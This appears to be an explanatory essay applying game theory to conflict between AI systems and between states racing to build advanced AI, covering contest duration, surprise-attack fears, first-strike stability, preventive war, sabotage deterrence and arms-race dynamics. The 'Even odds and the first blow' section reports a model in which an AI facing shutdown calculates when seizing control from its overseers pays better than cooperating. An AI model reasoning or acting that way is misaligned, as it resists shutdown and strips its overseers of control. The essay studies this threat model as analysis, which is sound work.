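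The model predicts that equals fight longest, because small differences take many exchanges to detect. The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. If a single exchange has a typical error of 1, a difference of 0.5 is twice the error of the average after 16 exchanges. A difference of 0.1, a fifth as large, takes 400 exchanges to stand out as clearly, which is 25 times as many. Even between exact equals, a run of bad luck or the rising threshold eventually makes one give up.

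Enquist, Leimar and colleagues tested the model in 1990 on males of a small cichlid fish, *Nannacara anomala*. Their fights start with displays and tail beating, and may escalate to biting and mouth wrestling. Fights lasted longer and escalated further when the two fish were closer in weight. In a test published the following year, male bowl and doily spiders also fought longer when they were similar in size.

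Phil Taylor and Robert Elwood (2003) showed in *The mismeasure of animal contests* that closely matched animals can fight longer even if neither assesses its opponent. Imagine animals with strengths from 1 to 10, each of which fights for as many minutes as its own strength and then leaves. The weaker animal leaves first, which ends the fight. Pairs of equal strength fight for 5.5 minutes on average. Pairs that differ by 5 points average 3 minutes, because the weaker animal has a strength of 5 or less. The only pair that differs by 9 points fights for 1 minute.

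Researchers can tell the two explanations apart only by looking at each animal's strength as well as the difference between the two. If animals assess each other, a given loser should give up sooner against a stronger winner, but if each follows only its own limit, the winner's strength should not affect how long that loser lasts. Equal pairs offer another test. Two strong animals should fight longer than two weak ones if each follows its own limit, but not if they respond only to the difference between them. Taylor and Elwood's objection weakens the evidence that animals assess each other, but not the finding that closely matched animals tend to fight longer.

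### Which assumptions hold for AI systems?

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's model to a possible war between AI systems and humanity. He expects the two sides to disagree about their chances of winning, for reasons that apply only partly to a conflict between two AI systems.

Several of Goldstein's reasons also apply to two AI systems. A benchmark score does not translate into a chance of victory. Developers have little insight into how a trained system will pursue a goal, and it may behave differently outside the conditions they tested. The other reasons depend on differences between humans and machines, such as how fast they decide, which weapons can harm them and how they analyse evidence. Two similar AI systems would differ less in these respects.

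Even two copies of the same model could produce conflicting estimates, because each government would give its own secrets to its copy. A model that tends to tell users what they want to hear could also make both sides optimistic at once.

In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney considers states that race to build advanced AI. He notes that satellites can help a rival estimate a data centre's capacity, but can't show which algorithms run there or what the resulting system can do. Spies inside the leading project could provide some of this information. Delaney worries even more about commitment problems, in which a deal fails because one side cannot be trusted to keep it.

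The models of duration fit AI systems less well. Software does not tire, but a long contest still uses up computing power, drones or undisclosed software flaws, and the owner can set a budget. If each system gives up only when its own budget runs out, the smaller budget determines how long the contest lasts, as in Taylor and Elwood's example. Sequential assessment requires that fighting reveal strength and that strength stay roughly constant. A cyber attacker can hold back its best method, and a developer can update a system during a campaign, so earlier exchanges may be a poor guide to later ones. If a single devastating strike ended the contest, there would be no series of exchanges to learn from.

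Two trading programs or cyber agents may complete 400 exchanges in seconds. By the model's standards, that many exchanges is a long contest between near equals, but it could end before either owner notices it.

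## When does it pay to strike first?

A government that wants peace may still attack if it thinks its rival is about to attack and that whoever strikes first will do much better. This is called a pre-emptive attack, as distinct from a preventive attack, which a side makes because it expects to be weaker later.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The standard analysis comes from *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960). In Schelling's example, a householder takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

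The table gives one version of the problem, with A's payoff first.

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A strikes** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

As in the earlier game between A and B, peace is best for both. Let q be the chance, in A's estimation, that B will strike. A's average payoffs are then

Strike: 3(1 − q) + 1q = 3 − 2q

Wait: 4(1 − q) + 0q = 4 − 4q

Striking is better when q is more than 50%. Below that, A should wait.

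The 50% comes from the cost of two possible mistakes. If A strikes an opponent that would have waited, it gets 3 when it could have had 4. If A waits for an opponent that strikes, it gets 0 when it could have had 1. Schelling's general rule is that striking pays when

q / (1 − q) > cost of striking needlessly / cost of waiting wrongly

Here either mistake lowers a side's payoff by 1, so striking first is better when the rival is more likely than not to attack. Now suppose a surprise attack works better and gives the attacker 3.8. Striking needlessly then lowers the payoff by only 0.2, and the probability of attack needed to justify striking first falls from 50% to about 17%. A side that was 80% sure of its rival's restraint would now attack, even though it still prefers peace to a successful surprise attack.

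### Does fear feed on itself?

Schelling found that a small suspicion between two calculating players who know the risks does not grow as each considers what the other suspects. He gave each player a known chance of attacking when it should not, whether from irrationality, a misread situation or an accident. If both chances are below the threshold, each player can see that neither has a reason to pre-empt, and the danger is no greater than the original risk of a mistake. If one player's chance is above the threshold, the other attacks to forestall it, and the first foresees this and attacks too. War then becomes certain, so there is no intermediate level of danger.

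Fear builds up when people react nervously. A householder who sees a burglar's hand shake becomes more likely to fire, which frightens the burglar further.

Schelling showed that warning systems can have the same effect even if nobody panics. A warning system can miss a real attack, or mistake a seagull for a bomber and set off an unprovoked "retaliation". For a given budget, reducing one error increases the other. A side that becomes more afraid of attack will reasonably make its system more sensitive, which raises the chance that it will attack by mistake. Its rival then has more to fear, so it makes its own system more sensitive too.

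Both sides would be safer with less sensitive warning systems. In Schelling's model, if the two sides are equally likely to attack deliberately and must have identical warning systems, the best arrangement is to have none. An agreement to reduce sensitivity would be hard to enforce, because sensitivity depends on how much evidence commanders will demand in a future emergency, and inspectors can't determine that from the equipment. A limit on an alarm threshold set in software would also be hard to enforce, since an operator could change the threshold minutes after an inspection.

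### How a few aggressors can frighten everyone

Schelling's calculating players know how likely an unprovoked attack is. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, studied sides that are unsure of each other's motives. Their model concerns the decision to acquire weapons, but they note that it can also describe a decision to attack. A simplified variant shows how the fear spreads. A side strikes if

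(1 − q)(g − c) + qd > 0

The chance that the other side strikes is again q, and the value of peace is c, set at 0.95. The private gain from striking a peaceful opponent is g, which varies evenly from 0 to 1 across possible governments. Each government knows its own g but not its rival's. The benefit of not going second when the other side strikes is d.

The process runs in rounds of reasoning, before anyone acts. With d = 0.5, it goes as follows.

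1. Nobody expects an attack, so only a government that likes attacking better than peace will strike. That means a g above 0.95, which is true of 5% of governments.
2. Everyone realises that one possible rival in twenty will strike. A government with a g of 0.93 loses 0.02 if it attacks a peaceful rival, but it gains 0.5 if the rival turns out to be an aggressor. The small chance of the large gain is now worth more, so it strikes too. The share rises to 7.6%.
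3. Governments now have to fear these reluctant attackers as well as the original aggressors. This tips those with a g down to about 0.91, and the share rises to 9.1%.
4. The additions keep shrinking, because each new group of attackers is smaller than the last and frightens fewer others. The share settles at about 11.5%.

More than half of those who strike at the end would have preferred peace. With d = 0.7, the first rounds look similar, but the process does not stop.

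| Round | Share striking, d = 0.5 | Share striking, d = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 7.6% | 8.7% |
| 3 | 9.1% | 11.7% |
| 4 | 10.0% | 14.2% |
| 8 | 11.3% | 24.0% |
| 12 | 11.5% | 45.3% |
| 14 | 11.5% | 100% |

The additions in the right-hand column shrink until the sixth round and then grow. By the fourteenth round, even a government that would gain nothing from attacking a peaceful rival strikes, because it is sure its rival will.

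The change from one pattern to the other is abrupt. At d = 0.60 the process stops at 20%, and at 0.61 it never stops. A sudden alarm can have the same effect as a higher d. With d = 0.5, if something persuaded both sides that the chance of an attack was above about 43.5%, their fear would grow until both struck.

The outcome can be even worse in Baliga and Sjöström's original model, where everyone arms if the governments' arming costs are spread evenly, however rare the true aggressors are. The fear stops spreading only if governments with low arming costs are scarce enough. It cannot spread at all if both sides are certain of one side's motives. Openness by one side could therefore be enough to prevent it, though that government would need some way to prove what its AI system would do.

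Talking can help too, even when nothing binds the speakers to their word. Baliga and Sjöström describe an arrangement in which ordinary governments send a friendly message, and so do the most aggressive ones, which hope to catch a rival unarmed. Governments that mainly want to match their rival send a hostile message. If both sides send hostile messages, both hold back, because each has shown that it is not a true aggressor. If both send friendly messages, ordinary governments take the small risk of trusting their rival. When aggressors are rare, nearly every pair avoids an arms race.

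This remedy fails if the first-strike advantage is so large that a government would attack a rival it knew to be peaceful. It also fails if the danger comes from faulty warning systems, because sincere assurances do not prevent false alarms. Baliga and Sjöström cite the political scientist Robert Jervis on the outbreak of war in 1914, when each continental power believed striking first would bring a major military advantage. Even a country that preferred peace felt great pressure to act before the others' intentions were clear.

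### Second-strike capability

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate effectively after absorbing an attack. Suppose that successful retaliation changes two payoffs in the first table, cutting the attacker's from 3.8 to 1 and raising the victim's from 0 to 1. The threshold then depends on how likely the retaliation is to work.

| Chance that retaliation works | Striking pays if the rival's chance of striking exceeds |
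|---|---|
| 0% | 17% |
| 25% | 55% |
| 50% | 76% |
| 75% | 90% |
| 100% | Never pays |

With these payoffs, even an unreliable second strike greatly reduces the incentive to strike first. A one-in-four chance of retaliation would more than triple the level of fear needed to provoke an attack.

Equal forces do not guarantee protection against a first strike. At the end of the 1950s, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter warned in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that deterrence "is not automatic". He criticised treating the arms race as a matter of matching the other side's striking forces. A university teaching page, *The Strategic Nuclear Balance during the Cold War*, contrasts two periods of rough balance. From 1953 to 1961, each superpower could have largely prevented retaliation by striking first, which the page calls a "delicate balance". From 1968, both had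 secure second-strike forces, a situation the page calls mutual deterrence.

Schelling pointed out that, contrary to the usual view of disarmament, having fewer weapons can increase the danger of surprise attack. Suppose that each missile has an even chance of destroying one enemy missile on the ground, and that a side needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack. If a treaty allows each side 400 missiles, a victim keeps about 200 after the attacker has fired everything. If it allows 150, the victim keeps about 75, which is too few to deter an attack even though the two sides started out equal.

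A side can gain by making its own surprise attack less likely to succeed. Schelling compared two rivals to business partners who don't quite trust each other and keep separate padlocks on their vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they can't do business. By the same logic, a government may gain by paying to improve its rival's warning of an attack.

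### An index of first-strike stability

Glenn Kent and David Thaler turned these ideas into a measure in RAND's *First-Strike Stability*, published in 1989 by the American research organisation. First-strike stability, in their sense, is close to crisis stability but depends on whether each superpower thinks that the other has a motive to strike first. Canavan (2001), in *Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements*, writes the index that such analyses use as

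I = (C₁ / C₂) × (C₁′ / C₂′)

C₁ is the cost of a war to one side if it strikes first, and C₂ is the cost if it strikes second. C₁′ and C₂′ are the corresponding costs for the other side. An index of 1 means that striking first does not reduce the cost. An index near 0 means that it reduces the cost greatly, so each side has a strong reason to strike first and knows that the other does too.

The index compares each side's two options, not the two sides' strength, so equal forces can be unstable and unequal ones stable, as two invented cases show.

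| Forces | A's cost if first / second | B's cost if first / second | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal and exposed | 20 / 100 | 20 / 100 | 0.04 |
| Unequal and protected | 45 / 50 | 90 / 100 | 0.81 |

In the second case B would suffer twice as much as A in any war, but neither gains much by starting it.

Striking first can pay when missiles carry several warheads. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in known locations, each missile has three warheads, and two warheads are enough to destroy a missile. An attacker can destroy all 100 enemy missiles with 67 of its own and keep 33. If each missile had only one warhead, the attacker would use all 100 to destroy 50 and have none left, while the enemy would still have 50.

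Canavan calculated the effect for a more realistic pair of equal forces, each with 500 exposed missiles and 250 protected ones. As both sides increased the warheads on each exposed missile from one to three, the index fell to about 0.4, even though the forces stayed equal.

*A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) concluded that the type and basing of American and Soviet forces mattered more for stability than the number of weapons. Cutting the number alone might make a first strike more tempting. *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* (Kent and Thaler, 1990) found that a nationwide missile defence on either side would generally reduce stability. A defence that could not stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that the victim of a first strike had left.

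The index is only as reliable as its cost estimates. Canavan's costs include both the harm a side suffers and how far it falls short of the harm it wanted to do to the enemy, and the analyst has to decide how to weigh the two. As he acknowledges, a rival's aims and its likelihood of striking first matter more than the details of its forces, and analysts can't directly observe either one.

### What changes when the target is software?

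To retaliate, a country must have weapons that survive the attack, and it must detect the attack, decide on a response and get the order through. If each of these four requirements has a 90% chance of being met, retaliation works only about 66% of the time. An attacker can therefore target the weakest step instead of the weapons.

In the 1980s, American officials worried that sabotage or jamming could cripple the systems that control nuclear forces. More recently, a RAND paper on nuclear stability between the United States and Russia listed cyberattacks and reliance on vulnerable warning satellites among the pressures to escalate in a crisis. Relying on one AI system for more of the detection and decision-making could concentrate the risk. If disabling that system cut the chance of retaliation from 75% to 25%, the threshold in the earlier example would fall from 90% to 55%.

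An attack on software may also fail, which favours restraint. A planner can test a missile on a range, but usually can't test an intrusion on the real target without risking that the target will discover and fix the flaw. In Schelling's model, suppose that peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth 1.5 to the attacker and −1.5 to the victim, and a fight without surprise is worth 0. If surprise always works, each side does better by attacking, whatever it expects the other to do. If surprise works only 40% of the time, attacking a waiting rival is worth 0.6 on average, and a side should wait unless it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 40%.

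An owner can copy an AI system cheaply and store the copies in many places, much as navies hide missiles on submarines. A rival that can't count the copies can't be sure of destroying them all. If an attack has an 80% chance of destroying each of ten backups, and the backups fail independently, at least one survives 89% of the time. But identical copies tend to share flaws. If malicious code has an 80% chance of working on all ten and otherwise works on none, the chance that any survive is 20%. Running different models on different hardware would restore some protection.

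A stored copy of an AI system can't retaliate by itself. It needs working computers, electricity, a connection to the forces it directs and people willing to give it authority. A backup disconnected from every network is safest from intrusion but takes longest to bring into use. Such a backup may deter a rival in a long conflict, but not one that expects to win within an hour.

Fast software can shorten the victim's warning, which makes a surprise attack more rewarding. It can also help the defender notice an attack and respond sooner. If the response is quick enough, an attacker that hoped for 3.8 ends up in the ordinary fight worth 1, and has little reason left to strike first. The net effect depends on whether speed improves the surprise attack or the response more.

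Frequent decisions add a separate risk. In another version of Schelling's game, the sides take turns and either may attack by mistake on any turn. With the payoffs in the first table, a side that strikes on its own turn is sure of 3. If it waits until the confrontation ends, it gets 4 unless the rival attacks, so striking is the better choice once the rival's total chance of a mistake exceeds 25%. If only the rival makes such mistakes, with a probability of 0.1% per turn, the total passes 25% in a confrontation of 288 turns. That many turns would take more than nine months at one a day, but under five minutes at one a second. This danger arises only if each turn carries its own risk. If faster software spreads the same total risk over more turns, Schelling found that the number of turns makes no difference.

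**Doubt about who attacked.** The threat of retaliation deters an attacker only if the attacker expects to be identified. If a victim can retaliate 75% of the time but correctly identifies the attacker only half the time, the chance that it retaliates against the attacker is 37.5%. In the earlier example, this lowers the threshold from 90% to 67%.

If one of two open rivals is attacked during a crisis, it will probably suspect the other at once, which restores some deterrence. But a third party could exploit that suspicion to start a war by attacking one of them and leaving false evidence. A victim that is unsure who attacked it has good reason to investigate before responding, if its ability to respond will survive the delay. Secure copies and command links make this uncertainty easier to tolerate because they protect that ability.

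### Even odds and the first blow

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) analyses a related choice for a single AI system whose human overseers might shut it down. The system earns a reward r at each step and values each later step 1% less than the one before. If it cooperates, it faces a 1% chance of shutdown at every step, and its future is worth about 50r. If it seizes control, its future is worth 99r minus whatever it loses by doing so. Seizing control is therefore the better choice if the system loses less than about 49r by doing so.

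Saklakov assumes that the attack always succeeds, and leaves contests between several AI systems for later work. Success would be much less certain against a matched rival. If the same risk came from such a rival, and failure left the attacker with nothing, an attack would need about a 51% chance of success to be worthwhile, even if it had no other downside. A system with even odds would do slightly better by waiting. If going first raised its odds to 70%, attacking would again be worth considerably more than waiting.

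Matched systems may also be unable to tell in advance which of them would strike first. Canavan found that this uncertainty can keep two equal sides out of a crisis. With five warheads on each exposed missile, he put the loss from war at 0.33 for the side that struck first and 0.74 for the side that struck second. Staying out carried a loss of 0.38, because each side would have to give up its aims. A side with an even chance of striking first would expect a loss of about 0.54 from war, so it would rather stay out. It would prefer this as long as its chance of striking first was below about 88%, so a system that was reliably faster than its rival could lose this reason to stay out.

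The same uncertainty gives no protection once a crisis has begun. A side that sees an opening knows that it can go first and that its rival would strike if the rival got the next opening. In Canavan's model, that side strikes first and accepts the 0.33 outcome.

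## Does a short-lived balance give a reason to attack early?

Two AI systems may stay evenly matched for only a few months, because a new model or training method can put either side ahead. A government that expects to fall behind may decide to fight while its chances are still even. Proof that the rival currently has no plans to attack does not remove this motive for a preventive attack.

### Powell's commitment problem

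In 2006 the political scientist Robert Powell showed how a coming shift in strength can lead to war between rational governments, even if they agree on how large the shift will be. In his model, two sides divide a prize worth 1, such as a year's income from a territory, in each of many periods. Either side can fight instead, and the winner then keeps the prize permanently.

Suppose A has a 50% chance of winning now but only a 20% chance from the next period on. A war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1 per period.

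1. If A fights now, it gets 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 per period on average, starting today.
2. If A keeps the peace, the most that B can give it today is the whole prize, worth 1.
3. From the next period, B could get 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 by fighting, so it will not settle for less. That leaves A with at most 0.3 per period.
4. A cares less about later periods than about today. With a discount factor of 0.9, a gain in the next period is worth 90% as much as the same gain now.

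With a discount factor of δ, fighting is worth 0.4 / (1 − δ) to A, and peace is worth at most 1 + 0.3δ / (1 − δ).

| Discount factor | Fighting now | Best possible peace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 0.95 | 8.0 | 6.7 |

A attacks if its discount factor is above about 0.86, so patience makes war more likely here. A patient government gives more weight to the many later periods when it will be weak than to one generous settlement today.

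At a discount factor of 0.9, B could prevent the war by giving A the whole prize today and 0.35 in every later period, instead of 0.3. Peace would then be worth 4.15 to A and 5.85 to B, while fighting now is worth 4.0 to each. But once B was stronger, it could get 0.7 per period by fighting and only 0.65 by keeping its promise. A can foresee this commitment problem, so it does not believe the promise.

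A faster shift gives A more reason to attack early. If the shift takes a year and A's yearly discount factor is 0.8, A prefers peace, because B can compensate it with the whole prize for a year. If the shift takes a month, A's discount factor over that month is about 0.98, and A attacks because B can offer only one month's income.

When the shift is almost immediate, A has a reason to attack if its chance of winning will fall by more than the two sides' combined losses from fighting, measured as a share of the prize's value. In the example, the chance falls by 0.3 and the losses add up to 0.2. If each side lost only 0.01 by fighting, a fall of 0.03 would be enough. If A starts with an even chance, that chance can fall by at most 0.5, so A would have no such reason if the combined losses were more than half the prize's value, as they probably would be in a nuclear war.

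A short-lived balance gives one side a reason to attack early when that side learns it is about to fall behind and still has time to act. Matched strength alone does not create this motive. If A's chance of winning were equally likely to rise to 80% or fall to 20%, A could expect up to 0.6 per period from later settlements, which is better than fighting now.

### Would an AI lead overturn nuclear deterrence?

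The United States and China, the countries most likely to lead in AI, both have nuclear weapons. Fearon, whose bargaining model Powell built on, argues that even superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks) would not let either conquer the other. He makes this argument in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House.

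To escape retaliation, an attacker would need either a first strike that disabled all the rival's nuclear forces or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon points out that a disarming strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps, and that nobody could test the whole operation in advance. If 1,000 independent steps each had a 99.9% chance of success, the chance that all succeeded would be 37%. The rival could also make a disarming strike harder with decoys, randomly chosen routes and control systems disconnected from outside networks. It could get around even a perfect missile defence by smuggling weapons into the attacker's country.

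Fearon uses North Korea to show how even a modest nuclear arsenal can deter invasion. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but the United States cannot safely invade it despite having thousands more warheads. If AI does not change this, a nuclear-armed state that falls behind can still protect its survival, so it has much less reason to start a preventive war.

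Lesser interests are less safe. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help a state seize territory that its rival does not consider vital. He also mentions a possible Chinese attempt to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Goldstein and Salib similarly argue that if deterrence holds, a United States that lost the race to build AGI could still defend its own territory but could no longer police the globe (*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, 2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

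Goldstein and Salib also write that the only state with AGI might attack preventively, before its rivals caught up. If AGI seemed able to disable nuclear arsenals, they expect governments to respond by letting more people order a launch, or by building systems that fire automatically unless someone regularly stops them. These measures might preserve deterrence but would make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

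In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply to Fearon that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. Fearon largely grants this. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and sees more danger in two sides' fear of each other during an intense crisis. Rendall and colleagues are also less confident than Fearon about the technology, suggesting that people trying to work out whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

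Rendall and colleagues still give several reasons to doubt that a preventive war would follow. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine going to war with a nuclear power over research that seems harmless. Rendall and colleagues think war would become more likely if a rival's systems were visibly improving themselves very quickly. They note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis rather than accept a threatening change.

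### Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

A government that feared a rival's AI programme could attack the programme itself instead of starting a general war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence based on this threat, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

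AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* summarises why rivals have a reason to sabotage a state's project to build superintelligence. If the state keeps control of the superintelligence, it could threaten its rivals' security, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. A state that expects sabotage may decide not to make a bid for dominance. The possible attacks range from covertly spoiling a model's training to destroying data centres.

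In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and estimates how likely each is, assuming the earlier ones hold. His example is an American lead over China, though the roles could be reversed.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | 70% |
| China then delays the American programme by at least six months through attacks | 60% |
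| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as described. They are one analyst's judgements, but they show how a plausible argument becomes fairly unlikely to hold when it needs three uncertain things to happen.

The second claim depends on Powell's problem. The United States could promise not to overthrow China's government, but Delaney doubts that anything would hold it to that promise once it was dominant. One partial solution he considers is for American developers to train their AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to create a successor without the same restriction. But the United States might not want such a tight limit, and China would need a way to check that the restriction was real.

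The best-known objections come from three RAND researchers, one of whom, Mazarr, restates them in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They doubt that the threat is credible, because neither country could strike hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also doubt that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. And they see no obvious point at which to attack, because progress is likely to come in many small steps. They warn that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other for signs that it was time to attack.

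The missing trigger may matter less than the RAND researchers think. Delaney notes that Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but the uncertainty still discourages incursions. An attacker could also begin with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, which would show what it would not tolerate and leave time to negotiate. Gradual sabotage also weakens the objection about hundreds of targets, since the attacker need not destroy them all at once. It does not solve the intelligence problem, because a state that misjudges its rival's progress will still attack at the wrong time or not at all.

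Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that capable states would probably threaten to sabotage any project that seemed about to endanger their survival. On this view, governments cannot choose to do without MAIM, so the practical task is to make it more stable.

Mazarr also objects to the comparison with the Cold War. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on each side being ready to strike first. MAIM would therefore reward a developer for hiding its progress and for moving quickly through the period when an attack could still stop it.

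Better defences might make MAIM more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise concludes that a balance based on sabotage is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and disrupt it. Delaney infers that a supporter of MAIM should want data centres to have less than the highest level of cybersecurity.

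*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making AI programmes resilient enough that attacking them achieves little. In Powell's terms, this lowers the benefit of a preventive attack, whereas MAIM tries to stop the shift in strength that creates the motive for one.

Sabotage also differs from the war in Powell's model because that war settles the dispute for good. A cyberattack that delays a rival by six months leaves the attacker with the same problem when the delay ends. But it may require few resources, and Mueller, in the RAND and Perry World House volume, warns that such an attack can be tempting even when it has little chance of success.

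### Deploying first instead of attacking

A government that fears losing the race can also deploy its own system before it is safe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two rivals that each decide whether to deploy a powerful AI. "Preemption" in the title means deploying first, not attacking the other side.

Suppose that the winner's prize is worth 5 and deployment costs 1. The AI has an 80% chance of being safe, and if it is not, the resulting disaster costs each side 20. If the side that comes second gets none of the prize, the average payoffs are

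Deploy first: 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 20 − 1 = −1

Come second: −0.2 × 20 = −4

The expected payoff from deploying first is negative, but it is 3 higher than from coming second. If each side lost 40 in the disaster, the payoffs would be −5 and −8, still 3 apart. The size of the loss doesn't affect the choice, because both sides suffer it whichever of them deploys. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a side that waits avoids the disaster, so a more terrible war is a stronger deterrent.

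Each side has more reason to deploy first if it trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. If each thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance, coming second is worth −6, and the advantage of deploying first grows from 3 to 5. As a result, the governments most worried about catastrophe could be the quickest to deploy.

These results depend on the assumption that one side will deploy if the other does not. If both could wait, each would get 0, which is better than −1, and neither would want to deploy alone. Tan recognises that the model describes a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. Before that point, the harm a disaster would cause can still restrain both sides.

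Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model the earlier choice between racing and pausing, assuming that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the two states are almost equal and neither thinks a catastrophe would be very harmful, racing is the only stable outcome, because a small sacrifice of safety may be enough to win. If they expect more harm, a joint pause also becomes stable, though each side must trust the other to keep it. If they expect enough harm, pausing is in each state's own interest.

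### Would better information help?

In the same volume as Fearon, Kreps argues that the ambiguous period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous. States know something powerful may be coming but cannot judge how close their rivals are, so they assume the worst. She compares this period to 1945–1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to repeated crises. She would therefore prefer faster development, provided governments could observe signs of each other's progress, such as test results and computing power in use.

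Kreps assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away. By 2026, according to Rendall and colleagues, many people expected it within a decade. A shorter wait would reduce the time spent in ambiguity but also leave less time to build the openness her argument depends on. Brundage, another contributor, warns that the strategic situation could change within weeks or months, and that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety. Kreps also acknowledges that a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides its own.

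Some uncertainty may even encourage restraint. Roussel and colleagues found that a pause is rational in more situations when states are moderately unsure whether superintelligence is achievable. A government that doubts anyone can win has less reason to race. Kreps worries about a different uncertainty, in which a government has more reason to race because it suspects its rival is about to win.

Tan argues that better information would have opposite effects early and late in the race. While reliable monitoring shows that the rival is years from success, the leader has time to work on safety. When it shows that the leader is about to succeed, the side that is behind may rush out an unsafe system as its last chance. Tan argues this informally and doesn't prove it in the model, but Powell's example suggests something similar. A government that is unsure who will pull ahead has little reason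 to attack, but it may have one once it finds out.

Tan proposes sharing the prize as a remedy for the final sprint. If the side that came second were guaranteed half of the prize, neither side would gain by deploying first. With the numbers above, a share of about 44% would be enough to stop either side from deploying before the expected benefits outweighed the risk to both.

Under this remedy, the winner has to hand over the share after it has become dominant, when the loser can no longer force it to, so the promise fails for the same reason as B's promise in Powell's model. Mueller lists technology-sharing agreements among the ways to discourage a preventive attack. Such an agreement would depend less on the winner's good faith if the sides exchanged the technology while they were still evenly matched.

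## How can automated systems escalate when no one has decided to?

Two governments that both want peace and plan no attack can still end up in a growing confrontation if each has an automated system that reacts to the other's. Each reaction can trigger one from the other system, and the exchange grows or dies out depending on how strongly the systems respond.

### The reaction multiplier

Suppose each side replies with an action r times as large as the other's last one, measured in aircraft sent or computers attacked. If the first action has size 100, the nth reply has size 100 × rⁿ.

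| Reply | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
| 5 | 33 | 100 | 249 |
| 10 | 11 | 100 | 619 |
| 20 | 1 | 100 | 3,834 |

The exchange dies out when r is below 1 and grows without limit when r is above 1. When r is exactly 1, it stays at the same level indefinitely.

If the sides respond differently, the exchange grows when the product of their multipliers is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. Suppose A answers with 1.5 times what it receives and B with 0.6 times. Each full round multiplies the exchange by 0.9, so it shrinks. If a software update raises B's multiplier to 0.7, the product becomes 1.05 and the exchange grows, even though B still answers every action with a smaller one. Neither owner can tell from its own system alone whether the exchange will grow. Two rivals that used the same model with the same instructions would share a multiplier, so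 neither would offset the other's overreaction.

Misperception can also push the product above 1. If each side means to answer with 5% less harm than it suffered but overestimates that harm by 10%, each reply is 0.95 × 1.1, or 1.045, times as harmful as the last. The harm per reply then grows tenfold in 53 replies, while both sides believe they are calming the exchange.

### Richardson's arms race

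Between the world wars, the British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson built a model of arms races on the same idea. If x and y are the two sides' levels of armament, then

dx/dt = ky − αx + g

dy/dt = lx − βy + h

The constants k and l measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's arms. α and β measure how much the burden of its own arms holds each side back. The remaining terms, g and h, stand for grievances or ambitions that would lead a side to arm even if its rival had no weapons. The arms race settles at a stable level only if

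αβ > kl

The race is stable only if restraint (αβ) outweighs reaction (kl). Suppose both sides start with no arms, with α = β = 0.5 and g = h = 10. If k = l = 0.4, αβ is 0.25 and kl is 0.16, so the race is stable. If k = l = 0.6, kl is 0.36 and the race is unstable.

| Year | Each side's arms, k = l = 0.4 | Each side's arms, k = l = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 63 | 172 |
| 20 | 86 | 639 |
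| 30 | 95 | 1,909 |

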